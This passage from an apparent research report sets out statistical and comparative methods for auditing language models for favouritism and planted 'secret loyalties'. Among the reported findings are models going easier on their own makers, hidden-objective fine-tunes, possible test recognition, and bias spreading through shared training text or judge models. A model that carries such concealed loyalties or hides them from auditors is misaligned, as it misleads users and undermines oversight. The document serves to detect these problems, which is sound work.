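Raw counts of wins can also mislead. Google was the most common provider in 27–43% of scenarios, depending on the model, but its services suited 28 of the 30 scenarios, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 scenarios that all three companies could serve, most models chose Amazon more often than Google.

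Żatuchin's study gave a much lower average Gini index, 0.30. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because an answer about consultants can name five firms, while a program usually needs only one speech-recognition service. Żatuchin also compared only ten selected brands in each industry. An index from one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to whether the index from another is high.

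### Choosing a baseline

The Gini index measures how far a model's choices depart from equal treatment, which people would rarely expect from good advice, but the alternatives have different flaws.

| Baseline | Favouritism it can hide | Names it can wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | A push that lifts a weak product only to the average | Popular or better products |
| Market share | A push toward a large firm where a smaller one fits better | Specialists, free software and new products |
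| Search volume | A push toward firms that people look up because of advertising or scandal | Suppliers to businesses, which few consumers look up |
| Frequency in text | Anything learned from the text, including planted promotion | Good products that few people write about |
| Expert choice | Preferences that experts and the model share | Good options that experts overlook |

Market share can be a useful baseline. In the cloud-hosting figures of Zhang and colleagues, it showed that the anomaly was Microsoft's near absence rather than Amazon's lead. But the comparison depends on how the auditor defines the market. In Żatuchin's data, McKinsey had the second-highest average mention rate among the consulting firms but was only sixth by size. This gap is less suspicious given that Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG earn much of their revenue from auditing and tax work. Comparable figures are also often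 missing. Żatuchin found none for three of the 50 brands, and the figures for the rest were a mixture of audited accounts and estimates.

Search volume is available for far more names. Monaco and colleagues measured each brand's popularity by its average monthly Google searches in Italy. They included the 1,176 brands that at least one engine had mentioned five times or more in a sector. Popularity and mention rate were positively correlated in 23 of the 24 combinations of engine, sector and search setting. Brands in the most-searched fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand for the same engine and sector.

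Whether this counts as favouritism toward popular brands depends on the baseline. A tenfold increase in searches went with about 0.9 more mentions per 100 answers. A brand with a mention rate of 0.5% would therefore rise to 1.4%, compared with 5% if mentions were proportional to searches. The engines favoured popular brands relative to equal treatment, but mentioned the most popular ones less often than their share of searches would predict. Part of this shortfall may come from leaving out brands that the engines hardly ever mentioned. But Żatuchin found a similar pattern, with recommendations less concentrated than company size in all five industries.

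Web search did not change the advantage of popular brands. Each tenfold rise in searches for a brand added 0.87 points with web search off and 0.89 with it on. One reason may be that a model can put familiar names into its own search queries. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned appeared in its first search query, before it had seen any results, compared with 7% of the least popular. Describing the buyer reduced the advantage from 0.98 points to between 0.80 and 0.89, but the reduction was statistically significant for only two of the three descriptions. An auditor who asks only questions that don't describe the buyer may overestimate how much popular brands gain in longer conversations.

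To search such data for anomalies, the auditor can fit a line relating popularity to mention rate and use it to estimate each name's expected rate. The fit will be loose, since the highest rank correlation Monaco and colleagues found was 0.47, which leaves more than three-quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained. Merit, relevance to the prompts and favouritism all contribute to the remainder.

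Malthouse and colleagues compared several predictors of a brand's prominence across 82 brands. Search interest was the best, followed by online conversation about the brand. Advertising spending, news coverage and Wikipedia views added little in their preferred model. They searched for each brand together with its product category, because many brand names have other meanings. A better predictor is not necessarily a better baseline for an audit, because a baseline that predicted every mention rate perfectly would leave no anomalies, however unfair the model's choices were.

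Basing the expected rate on how often each name appears in the training text has the same problem. This method is probably closest to how a model learns which names to produce, but it builds any bias in the text into the expected rate. A company that flooded the web with promotional articles would raise its own expected rate. Auditors without the training text also have to rely on substitutes such as news archives.

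Comparing a model's choices with experts' choices comes closer to measuring merit. A study in *Nature Health*, led by Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University, compared models' drug recommendations with what doctors prescribe. The researchers analysed about 880,000 answers from five models, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement by JST, the Japanese agency that supported the work. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, reports that they wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient cases covering 123 combinations of a disease and a drug. Each case specified the active ingredient, so the model only had to choose a product.

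On average, 5.5 approved products contained the specified ingredient, but a single product received 97.5% of the first choices. The models mostly chose brand-name drugs, especially those that were prominent in Google searches or had their own Wikipedia page. Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, adds that the models tended not to recommend the products doctors prescribe most often or those approved recently, and that they recommended some products no longer on sale. In a simulation, replacing the prescribed products with the models' choices raised annual costs by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total.

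This is stronger evidence than a count of brands of running shoes, because products with the same active ingredient should differ little in medical merit. Prescriptions are still an imperfect standard, since they depend on insurers' rules and pharmacy stocks as well as doctors' judgement. Many generic drugs also go by the name of their ingredient, so asking for a product may invite a brand name. When the researchers told the models to prefer cheaper or generic products, the choices shifted somewhat but remained concentrated on a few products. The results show favouritism toward well-known products in general, but do not identify one manufacturer as the beneficiary.

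### Names that never appear

Counting the names in a model's answers cannot show which names are missing. Malthouse and colleagues therefore took most of their list of competitors from market data and brand surveys before counting. Several large brands received no recommendations, including L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer for hiking jackets, Black+Decker and Craftsman for drills, and Braun and Philips for coffee makers.

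All 240 lists in a category came from one short prompt, which makes these absences less striking. When 20 longer prompts described buyers and their needs without naming a brand, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When the prompts borrowed language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models evidently knew both brands but did not name them in response to the short prompt.

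An outside list of competitors differs from a candidate list because it includes every major firm in a field, whether or not anyone suspects the model of favouring that firm. An outside list works well for drills, where the main manufacturers are known, but less well for open questions such as which economist to read. An auditor can take names from both the answers and outside directories.

### Ranking the departures

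Ranking names by observed mentions divided by expected mentions can put rare names at the top by chance. Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 answers. The baseline predicts 0.1 mentions of a small firm and 100 of a large one, and the model names them 3 and 180 times. The ratios are 30 and 1.8, so the small firm ranks far higher based on only three answers. If the auditor counts mentions of 10,000 such small firms, one or two will probably reach three by chance.

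Drug-safety monitors have the same difficulty when they search reports of side effects for a drug and a symptom that occur together unusually often. The statistician William DuMouchel developed a gamma-Poisson method for this, which uses shrinkage to pull ratios based on little data toward the average. Let *N* be the observed count, *E* the expected count and λ the true ratio. The method assumes that *N* follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean λ*E*. It also assumes that the true ratios of different names follow a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b*. Once the auditor has seen the count, the average estimate of λ becomes

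(*a* + *N*) / (*b* + *E*).

With *a* = *b* = 2, the distribution starts with an average of 1, meaning no departure from the baseline. The formula then adds two mentions to both the observed and the expected count, which changes small counts a lot but large ones very little.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mentions | 0.1 | 100 |
| Observed mentions | 3 | 180 |
| Raw ratio | 30 | 1.8 |
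| Ratio after shrinkage | 5/2.1 ≈ 2.4 | 182/102 ≈ 1.8 |
| 5% lower bound | 0.94 | 1.57 |

The small firm still has the higher ratio after shrinkage, but the large firm ranks first by lower bound. Under the model's assumptions, each firm's true ratio has a 95% chance of lying above its lower bound. The large firm's bound is strong evidence of a departure from the baseline, while the small firm's true ratio could easily be 1. A rare name can still move up this ranking with a few more mentions. A fourth mention would raise the small firm's bound to 1.24, and a sixth would raise it to 1.90, above the large firm's.

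The value 2 for both parameters is only an illustration. DuMouchel's full method estimates the distribution of ratios from the data as a mixture of two gamma distributions, which allows most names to lie near the baseline and a few far above it.

The lower bounds are too high if the answers are not independent. If repeated answers to the same prompts carry only a tenth as much information as independent ones, the auditor can roughly correct for this by dividing both counts for the large firm by ten, to 18 observed and 10 expected. Its lower bound then falls from 1.57 to 1.10. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found a similar problem with AI search engines, where many apparent differences between the websites they cited were within the range of sampling noise.

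A ratio may differ from 1 and be precisely measured, yet still be common. If the true ratios follow a gamma distribution with shape and rate 2, about one name in eight has a ratio above 1.8, so the large firm would be one of many. More answers would narrow the range around its ratio but would not make the ratio more unusual. The auditor therefore needs to compare a flagged name's ratio with the spread of ratios among similar names, as well as with 1. Shrinkage also does not correct a wrong expected count. If the baseline assumes that people discuss a firm half as often as they do, the firm's ratio will be about 2 without any favouritism.

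### What counting misses and what it mistakes for tilt

Prompt wording is a serious problem for any count of names. Jack and colleagues found that the brands a model recommended overlapped slightly less between two wordings of the same request (0.29) than between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models given the same prompt (0.33). Increasing the models' reasoning effort made little difference. They conclude that counting mentions over a fixed set of prompts is an unsound way to measure a brand's visibility, and that using more prompts is unlikely to fix this.

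This criticism applies most strongly to companies that track a brand from week to week with a few prompts. An auditor can sample many wordings and look for a name that is unusually common across them. The high correlation between Żatuchin's two rounds does not answer the criticism, because both rounds used the same prompts. A better check is to write a second set of prompts independently and see whether the same names stand out.

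A count also misses favouritism that does not involve naming the beneficiary more often. It can even mislead, because a model that keeps mentioning a rival in order to criticise it would appear to favour that rival. Monaco and colleagues did not measure tone, though they found no unfavourable mentions in the answers they read. Counts from one task also may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between the providers that models chose when writing code from scratch and those they switched to when replacing a service in a user's code.

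The most common mistake is probably to confuse a name's popularity with favouritism by the model. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that their counts cannot show whether a model prefers a brand's name or the content of its pages, and they ran a separate experiment that changed the names on otherwise identical pages. A flagged name is therefore a lead to test on new prompts and by swapping the name for another.

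The opposite mistake is to excuse real favouritism because the beneficiary is popular. Google's services are so widely used that a model could favour them considerably without exceeding a baseline that allows generously for popularity. In the 15 scenarios that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could all serve, Google's own model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, preferred Google in eight, while most of the other models tended to prefer Amazon. Google's popularity was the same for every model, so it alone cannot explain the difference.

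## Comparing the same answers across many models

Comparing Gemini 1.5 Flash with other models revealed its preference for Google. Auditors can search for favouritism in the same way by putting the same questions to a model panel, a group of models from several developers. They count the names in every model's answers and flag any name that one model or one developer's models favour far more than the rest do. The other models' answers serve as the baseline, so the auditors don't need an outside one such as market share.

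Every model should be more likely to name a bank that is well known or suits the question, so comparing models largely cancels out the effects of popularity and merit. It also cancels out any favouritism that the models share.

### What a panel can find

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. They selected the people by prominence on Wikipedia rather than by guessing whom the models might favour. They then gave each model its own description in a new conversation and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

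Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The American models gave higher ratings mostly to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models favoured mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. An auditor could follow up these names, but the comparison changes the language as well as the developer's country, and both affected the ratings. Each model also rated its own text, so some of the differences may come from how the models read a description rather than how they wrote it.

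Buyl and colleagues decline to call any of the models neutral. A panel's average is only a point of comparison, and it depends on which models are included. If nine of ten models came from one country, the tenth could look anomalous simply because it came from another.

A panel can also separate a model's treatment of one entity from its general manner. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for comments, using 25 prompt templates. Judge models scored how favourable each comment was. Some stories are more damaging than others, and some models are gentler about everyone, so Finke and Casper fitted the equation

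*Y* = μ + model + story + judge + template + θ*χ* + error.

Here *Y* is the score, μ is the overall average, and the next four terms are the average effects of the model, story, judge and template. The variable *χ* is ½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ otherwise. The quantity θ measures how much more favourably a company's models treat that company than the other terms predict, as a fraction of the full scoring range.

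The estimate was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. An auditor who read only Grok's comments on xAI could not have known whether Grok was lenient or the scandals were minor, but could judge how damaging each story was by reading other models' comments on it.

The experiment does not explain the effect. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have trained for it deliberately, caused it as a side effect of other choices, or produced a model that developed the goal by itself. The effect appeared in models from four companies and was weakest in each company's newest model, which could mean that the companies are reducing the bias or that newer models are better at recognising a test.

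### How much models ordinarily differ

Finke and Casper knew which entity to examine for each model. An auditor without a candidate list has to compare every model on every name, and then needs to know how large a difference must be to count as unusual.

Suppose a model names an invented company, X, in 60 of 1,000 answers, while ten other models together name it in 200 of 10,000. The rates are 6% and 2%. Statisticians often compare rates by their odds, the number of answers with the name divided by the number without it, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

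ln[(60/940) / (200/9,800)] = ln 3.13 = 1.14.

If all the answers are independent, the standard error of this log-odds ratio is

√(1/60 + 1/940 + 1/200 + 1/9,800) = 0.151.

Dividing 1.14 by 0.151 gives a *z*-value of about 7.5. That would easily pass a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 names, which requires about 4.4.

But this test only rules out that all the models have the same underlying rate, which was never likely. Models learn from different text and different raters, so their rates differ even when nobody is favouring anyone. Suppose that, for names of this kind, models ordinarily differ with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds. The auditor should then ask how far the model lies from where another ordinary model might fall. The variance of that prediction has three parts: 0.0228 from sampling, 0.64 from ordinary variation between models, and 0.064 because ten models give only an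 approximate average. The predictive *z*-value is

1.14 / √(0.0228 + 0.64 + 0.064) = 1.34.

About one ordinary model in eleven would exceed this value. An auditor who searched 10,000 names and flagged every name above it would expect about 900 flags even if the model favoured no one. Collecting more answers would barely help, since even an unlimited number would raise *z* only to 1.36. To reach a *z* of 3, the model would have to name X in about 20% of its answers.

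The calculation treats the pooled rate of 2% as typical of the ten models. If their rates really vary this much, the models that name X most often pull the pooled rate up, so it is better to calculate each model's log-odds separately and average them. In this example that would raise *z* to about 1.7, which is still weak evidence in a search across many names. The ordinary variation between models is therefore the right standard for judging a difference, because sampling error alone is far too small.

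Hospital inspectors have the same problem when they compare death rates. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, explain that a test that assumes all hospitals have the same true death rate flags too many outliers, because the rates also differ for reasons such as imperfect adjustment for how ill patients are. In data on heart procedures at 88 hospitals, three methods that allowed for this variation flagged seven hospitals between them, but all three flagged only two of them. The uncorrected test flagged several more.

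The value of 0.8 is an illustration. An auditor would estimate the spread from the panel, using comparable names and leaving out the model under audit, since an extreme model would inflate the spread and make its own tilt harder to detect. The auditor should also leave out related models. If three of the ten comparison models came from the audited model's developer and shared its tilt, they would raise the baseline.

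*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested how much including a model's relatives in the comparison affects the results. It asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, usually eight times each. It scored each answer by −log₂ of its share among the other models' answers, with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave. An answer that made up a quarter of the other models' answers scored about 2 bits, and rarer answers scored more. Removing each model's relatives left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.993. The effect was largest in the biggest family, OpenAI's GPT models, where GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 25th to 17th most unusual.

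Some models also give unusual answers in general. In the census, 32% of the answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 matched no other model's. A panel search would probably flag Phi-4 for many names, mostly because its answers are so scattered. Parikh had a similar problem when looking for pairs of models that shared rare answers. A simple test flagged 259 of 5,460 pairs, but none remained after accounting for how often each model avoided common answers and how rare its alternatives tended to be. The adjusted test could easily have missed real links, since it had so few answers per pair. The result suggests that an audit should check whether a flagged name stands out among the model's other answers that differ from the panel's.

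### What models name and what they recommend

The largest panel study of brands is *How Language Models Learn Taste*, also by Parikh. It covered 102 models and 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers, between 30 September and 10 October 2026. Each model answered the one-name questions eight times per category and the two-step question four times. The consensus brand was the most common answer across the panel.

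| Question, for running shoes | Categories where the consensus differed from "Name" | Answers matching the brand the model itself usually named |
|---|---|---|
| "Name a running shoe brand. Reply with the name only." | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| "Choose a running shoe brand. Reply with the name only." | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| "Can you recommend a running shoe brand? Reply with the name only." | 16 of 42 | 57% |
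| "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?", followed by "Which one would you pick?" | 26 of 42 | 31% |

The models named Nike but picked Brooks. They also switched from Chrome to Firefox, from Google to DuckDuckGo, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from WhatsApp to Signal. The brands they named were market leaders, while those they picked were mostly smaller brands with a specialist following. Random variation cannot explain these changes, because when the answers to the "Name" question were split in half, both halves always had the same consensus.

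All the major developers' models showed this shift. For each of the 12 labs with at least three models in the panel, the consensus among its models changed in 55% to 74% of categories. An auditor comparing these labs would therefore see little unusual about Brooks, even though the models chose it far more often than they named it.

AI assistants were the exception. When asked to recommend one, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other labs' models named it in 15%. The difference in log-odds is about 4.2, more than five times the illustrative standard deviation of 0.8. Claude's quality is the same whichever model gives the recommendation, so it cannot explain the gap.

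One possible cause is that the models can identify who made them. Lehr and colleagues found that models tend to favour whichever assistant they are told they are, which happened in 20 of 24 tests with job candidates and software. An auditor could test for this here by telling Anthropic's models that they are Gemini and repeating the questions.

Parikh found no such preference for the labs' other products. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other labs' models did. This agrees with Finke and Casper's result for Google, but not with the earlier coding study in which Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured Google's services. The coding study tested an older model on a different task, so both results could be right, and how impartial a company looks could easily vary from one panel to another.

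The consensus also depends on how the question is asked. Removing the instruction to reply with only a name changed the consensus recommendation in 31% of categories. Rewording the request had less effect, changing the consensus in 3 to 5 of 39 categories in a test with 14 models. A panel should therefore include several formats as well as several wordings.

### How different models acquire the same preference

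*How Language Models Learn Taste* examined when the preference for brands such as Brooks forms. It used OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B, three open models whose developer published a copy after each stage of training. The models first learn to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, they then learn to imitate example answers. Next, in direct preference optimisation (DPO), they learn from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The final stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

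The base models already associated some of the recommended brands with advice. Tülu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10.

Parikh then gave every stage of each model a short list containing the brand that the panel named, the brand it picked and a third option. Parikh measured the probability of the picked brand relative to the named one, averaged over the 26 categories where they differed. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed this relative probability. DPO raised it by 24 percentage points in OLMo 3 7B, 11 in Tülu 3 8B and 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B, and reinforcement learning changed it little after that.

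Yet the preference data contained almost no brands. Among 260,000 pairs used for the OLMo 3 models, Parikh found only three in which the preferred answer to a recommendation request named the picked brand. The same training changed choices that had nothing to do with brands. Asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

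Parikh suspects that the models that judge training answers pass their own preferences on to the models being trained. GPT-4o rated the training answers for Tülu 3, and DPO moved Tülu's picks 8 points toward the brands GPT-4o recommends (90% interval: 2 to 14). The test used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. A similar test on the OLMo models, which had no single judge, showed no clear effect.

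These findings are only suggestive for commercial models, because one lab trained all three models with similar methods, and because OLMo 3 7B's sampled answers changed mainly during reinforcement learning, even though its probabilities changed during DPO. Still, the findings show that searching the preference data for a company's name cannot rule out that training on that data favoured the company.

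### Whether models can check one another

The essay that estimated about 25 high-priority suspects for secret loyalties also argues that models from different companies can be used to check one another. Someone has to install a secret loyalty, and one attacker is unlikely to get inside every leading company. If one company's model is loyal to a head of state, its competitors' models probably are not. An auditor could give all the models the same problem, have them verify one another's work, and then investigate any discrepancy.

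The essay contrasts this with misalignment, in which a model acquires harmful goals without anyone intending it. Misalignment could affect every company's models at once, because the companies all face the same technical difficulty. The essay also says cross-checking would fail if an attacker compromised all the companies, or if one company got so far ahead that no other model could check its work. It considers the second case more likely than not.

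Cross-checking is a good defence against an attacker who has access to one company. It is much weaker against outside influences that reach several companies, such as text that an attacker publishes and all of them collect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) identified 118 million articles from state media in public web collections used to train language models. In the English collection, the share of these articles from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages.

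State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so these figures are not evidence of a large tilt in English answers. The share is much higher in some languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. If several companies train on the same pages, their models could acquire the same tilt, and agreement between them could be mistaken for confirmation.

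Companies can also share a source of favouritism by using the same judge model, or by training on text that another company's model wrote. A single compromised judge could affect models at companies the attacker never infiltrated. Nobody has shown this happening with a secret loyalty, but Tülu's shift toward the brands GPT-4o favours suggests how an ordinary preference might spread.

Even when only one model has a secret loyalty, the panel will miss it if no prompt meets the activation condition. A discrepancy also does not show which model is at fault, because two models that learned from the same source could outvote a third that did not.

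### How similar the models' answers are

The value of a second model depends on how independent it is of the first. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto. They converted the answers to lists of numbers that represent meaning and compared them. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%, and some models produced the same phrases. They suggest shared data or text generated by other models as possible causes, and warn that combining several models may add little diversity.

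Similarity scores like these need a baseline too. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts as their baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still exceeded 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained after the stricter comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) concludes more generally that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how the researcher defines independence and which models and questions they include.

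The one-word census counts exact matches, so it does not need to measure similarity in meaning. In 28 of its 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. Toyota made up 94% of the answers for car brands. Models that did not give the most common answer often agreed on a second choice. For example, when asked for a brand, models that did not say Nike said Apple 89% of the time.

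Parikh compared 20 of the categories with older surveys of American students. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The tasks were not identical, because the students listed as many examples as they could and only their first answers counted. Word frequency does not explain the models' agreement, because their most common answer was also the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of the 96 categories.

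In the census, supervised fine-tuning moved open models closest to the panel's answers, whereas DPO mattered most in the brand study. These results are compatible because the census mostly measured which answer a model produces most readily, while the brand study measured how a model's pick moved away from that answer.

Models also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But with errors this similar, agreement between three models is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent experts.

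When models normally agree, one that favours an unusual name is easier to detect. But comparing the panel's answers cannot show whether Toyota deserves its 94%, and could even draw attention to the few models that name another manufacturer. An auditor still needs an outside baseline or a controlled experiment to find a tilt that all the models share.

### Tests that detect a difference without explaining it

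An auditor can also test whether two sets of answers come from the same output distribution, without first deciding what to count. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a two-sample test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether a company hosting a model is serving the version it advertises.

The test uses a measure of similarity between two answers, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues had most success with a simple one that counts the positions at which both answers contain the same token. If *P* and *Q* are the two output distributions, the distance between them is

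average similarity within *P* + average similarity within *Q* − 2 × average similarity between *P* and *Q*.

The maximum mean discrepancy is a measure of the distance between two distributions, and it is zero if they are identical. To find out whether an observed distance could be due to chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate the distance.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting compressed or watermarked versions of a model. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

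The test is less informative when the two models come from different companies. In the experiments, it told different models apart every time, except for some pairs within the Llama family. An auditor already knows that Claude and Gemini write differently, and a significant result could come from punctuation, length or tone.

Even a kernel that considers only company names would not identify the beneficiary. Suppose each answer names one company, and the kernel is 1 if two answers name the same company and 0 otherwise. The distance is then

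Σ (*p*ₑ − *q*ₑ)²,

where *p*ₑ and *q*ₑ are the two models' mention rates for company *e*. If one model names Alder in 60% of answers and Birch in 20%, and the other does the reverse, the distance is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. It would still be 0.32 if the models swapped places. To learn who gains, the auditor has to look at the separate rates, which means going back to counting names.

Two-sample tests are more useful for comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Companies' popularity and merit will usually have changed little between the two versions, so a sudden difference is a reason to count names again. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that hourly checks of 189 commercial services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. A panel's results therefore describe the models only as they were when the answers were collected. If an auditor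 collects one model's answers in June and another's in September, the first model may have changed in between without the auditor knowing.

Checking a model frequently for changes can be inexpensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. A tiny change in the model can change which token is more likely, so the auditor only has to check the first token. The method cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best approach that used only the model's answers.

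These tests can also raise false alarms and miss real changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model that arose because the companies hosting them used different software. The test also detected compression of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues' results were better on average, but they also found that one company's version of a Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. An auditor should therefore record which company hosted each model, and preferably test each model through more than one host.

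Favouritism toward a rarely mentioned company might change only a few words in a few answers, too few for a test of the whole text to detect. When the test does detect a change, the auditor still has to identify it by counting names, reading the answers or having another model describe how they differ.

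## Automatic descriptions of how two models differ

An auditor who knows that two models' answers differ can have another language model read the answers and describe the differences. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers what changed between two versions of a file. The auditor doesn't have to name an entity or choose a category such as tone or politics beforehand, so the method could find both an unexpected beneficiary and an unexpected form of favouritism. But researchers have mainly tested it on broad changes in behaviour, which are easier to find than a preference for one company.

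### Choosing a comparison model

Model diffing can reveal a tilt only if the comparison model lacks it or has it to a different degree.

| Comparison model | Tilt it can reveal | Tilt it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own base model | Anything that post-training added | Anything learned from the original training text |
| The previous release | Anything new in this release | Anything both releases share |
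| A rival company's model | Anything the rival lacks, whatever its origin | Anything both companies' models share |
| The same model without the product's system prompt | Anything written into that prompt | Anything in the weights |

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues for comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, because hidden objectives and similar problems typically enter during fine-tuning. This makes sense for a secret loyalty that someone added to a finished model, but the argument is weaker for accidental favouritism, which can start before fine-tuning. Tülu's base model, for example, already associated Firefox with advice about browsers. A base model also continues documents instead of answering questions, so comparing its answers with the fine-tuned model's would mostly show that difference.

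Two releases from the same company usually resemble each other much more closely than models from different companies do, so the list of differences is short. But if the earlier release already favoured the beneficiary, the comparison will not reveal it. Comparing the model with a rival's can expose favouritism that has been in every release, but the two models' answers will also differ in length, layout and many other unrelated ways. An auditor could compare the model with each of several other models and concentrate on the differences that keep appearing.

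### Describing differences from answers alone

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built a search that needs only black-box access. It has six steps:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
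3. The software replaces the labels "Model A" and "Model B" with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" become the same statement. It then groups statements with similar meanings.
4. Gemini summarises each group as a single hypothesis, for example that a model gives short answers.
5. The software restores the labels and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most statements in the group pointed to. It discards the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of the statements.
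6. A judge model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks each hypothesis against the original answers and then against answers to 500 new prompts.

For each new prompt, the judge sees the hypothesis and both answers in random order. It has to choose the answer that fits the hypothesis better, or neither, and its instructions do not reveal which model the hypothesis describes. Suppose that, over *n* prompts, the judge chooses the predicted model *r* times and the other model *w* times. Kempf and colleagues then calculate

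frequency = (*r* + *w*)/*n* and accuracy = *r*/(*r* + *w*).

Earlier work combined how often a difference appears and how reliably it points to the right model into one score, equivalent to (*r* − *w*)/*n*, where *r* and *w* count the prompts in which the difference points to the right and wrong model, and *n* is the total number of prompts. A difference that appears in 10% of prompts and always points to the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears in every prompt but points to the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for favouritism needs to tell these apart, because a strong preference in one market would appear in few prompts but reliably point to the right model.

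Kempf and colleagues tried the method on a version of Qwen 2.5 fine-tuned on risky financial advice, training that had also made it harmful more generally. The search correctly found that this version gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. On the new prompts, the hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). The most conspicuous difference was length. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. An auditor who sorted the hypotheses by frequency would have found the harmful advice far down the list.

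The search failed a second test, on a version of Google's Gemma 2 fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. It found real side effects of the fine-tuning, including shorter answers, repetition and invented facts, but not the assumption. The assumption did appear when Kempf and colleagues asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. However, another model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as well suited to bringing it out. When they collected 200 answers to each of those 57 from both models, fewer than 7% of the answers assumed the user was a woman, and the two models did not differ significantly. Reading these answers more carefully would not have helped, because the two models hardly differed in how often they made the assumption.

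The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about what to pack for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labelled only one of them as assuming a female user. Judging favouritism could be just as difficult, for instance when an answer calls one bank "a popular choice" without similar praise for the others.

Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a more realistic case because nobody had planted a difference. The search found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing one had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. But the hypotheses were only 63% accurate on average, compared with more than 87% for the two fine-tuned models. Ordinary releases seem to differ in subtler ways than models altered for an experiment.

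### How a summary can lose the beneficiary

Kempf and colleagues' method tends to produce general descriptions. They compared it with a method that passes the answers through a "reader" model and looks for differences in that model's internal features. This alternative reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw tables, where their method simply reported more tables. They suggest using the alternative to detect details such as particular tokens or formatting, and their own method for broader changes such as length or tone. General descriptions could be a drawback in an audit for favouritism, because a description such as "recommends specific products" omits the beneficiary's name.

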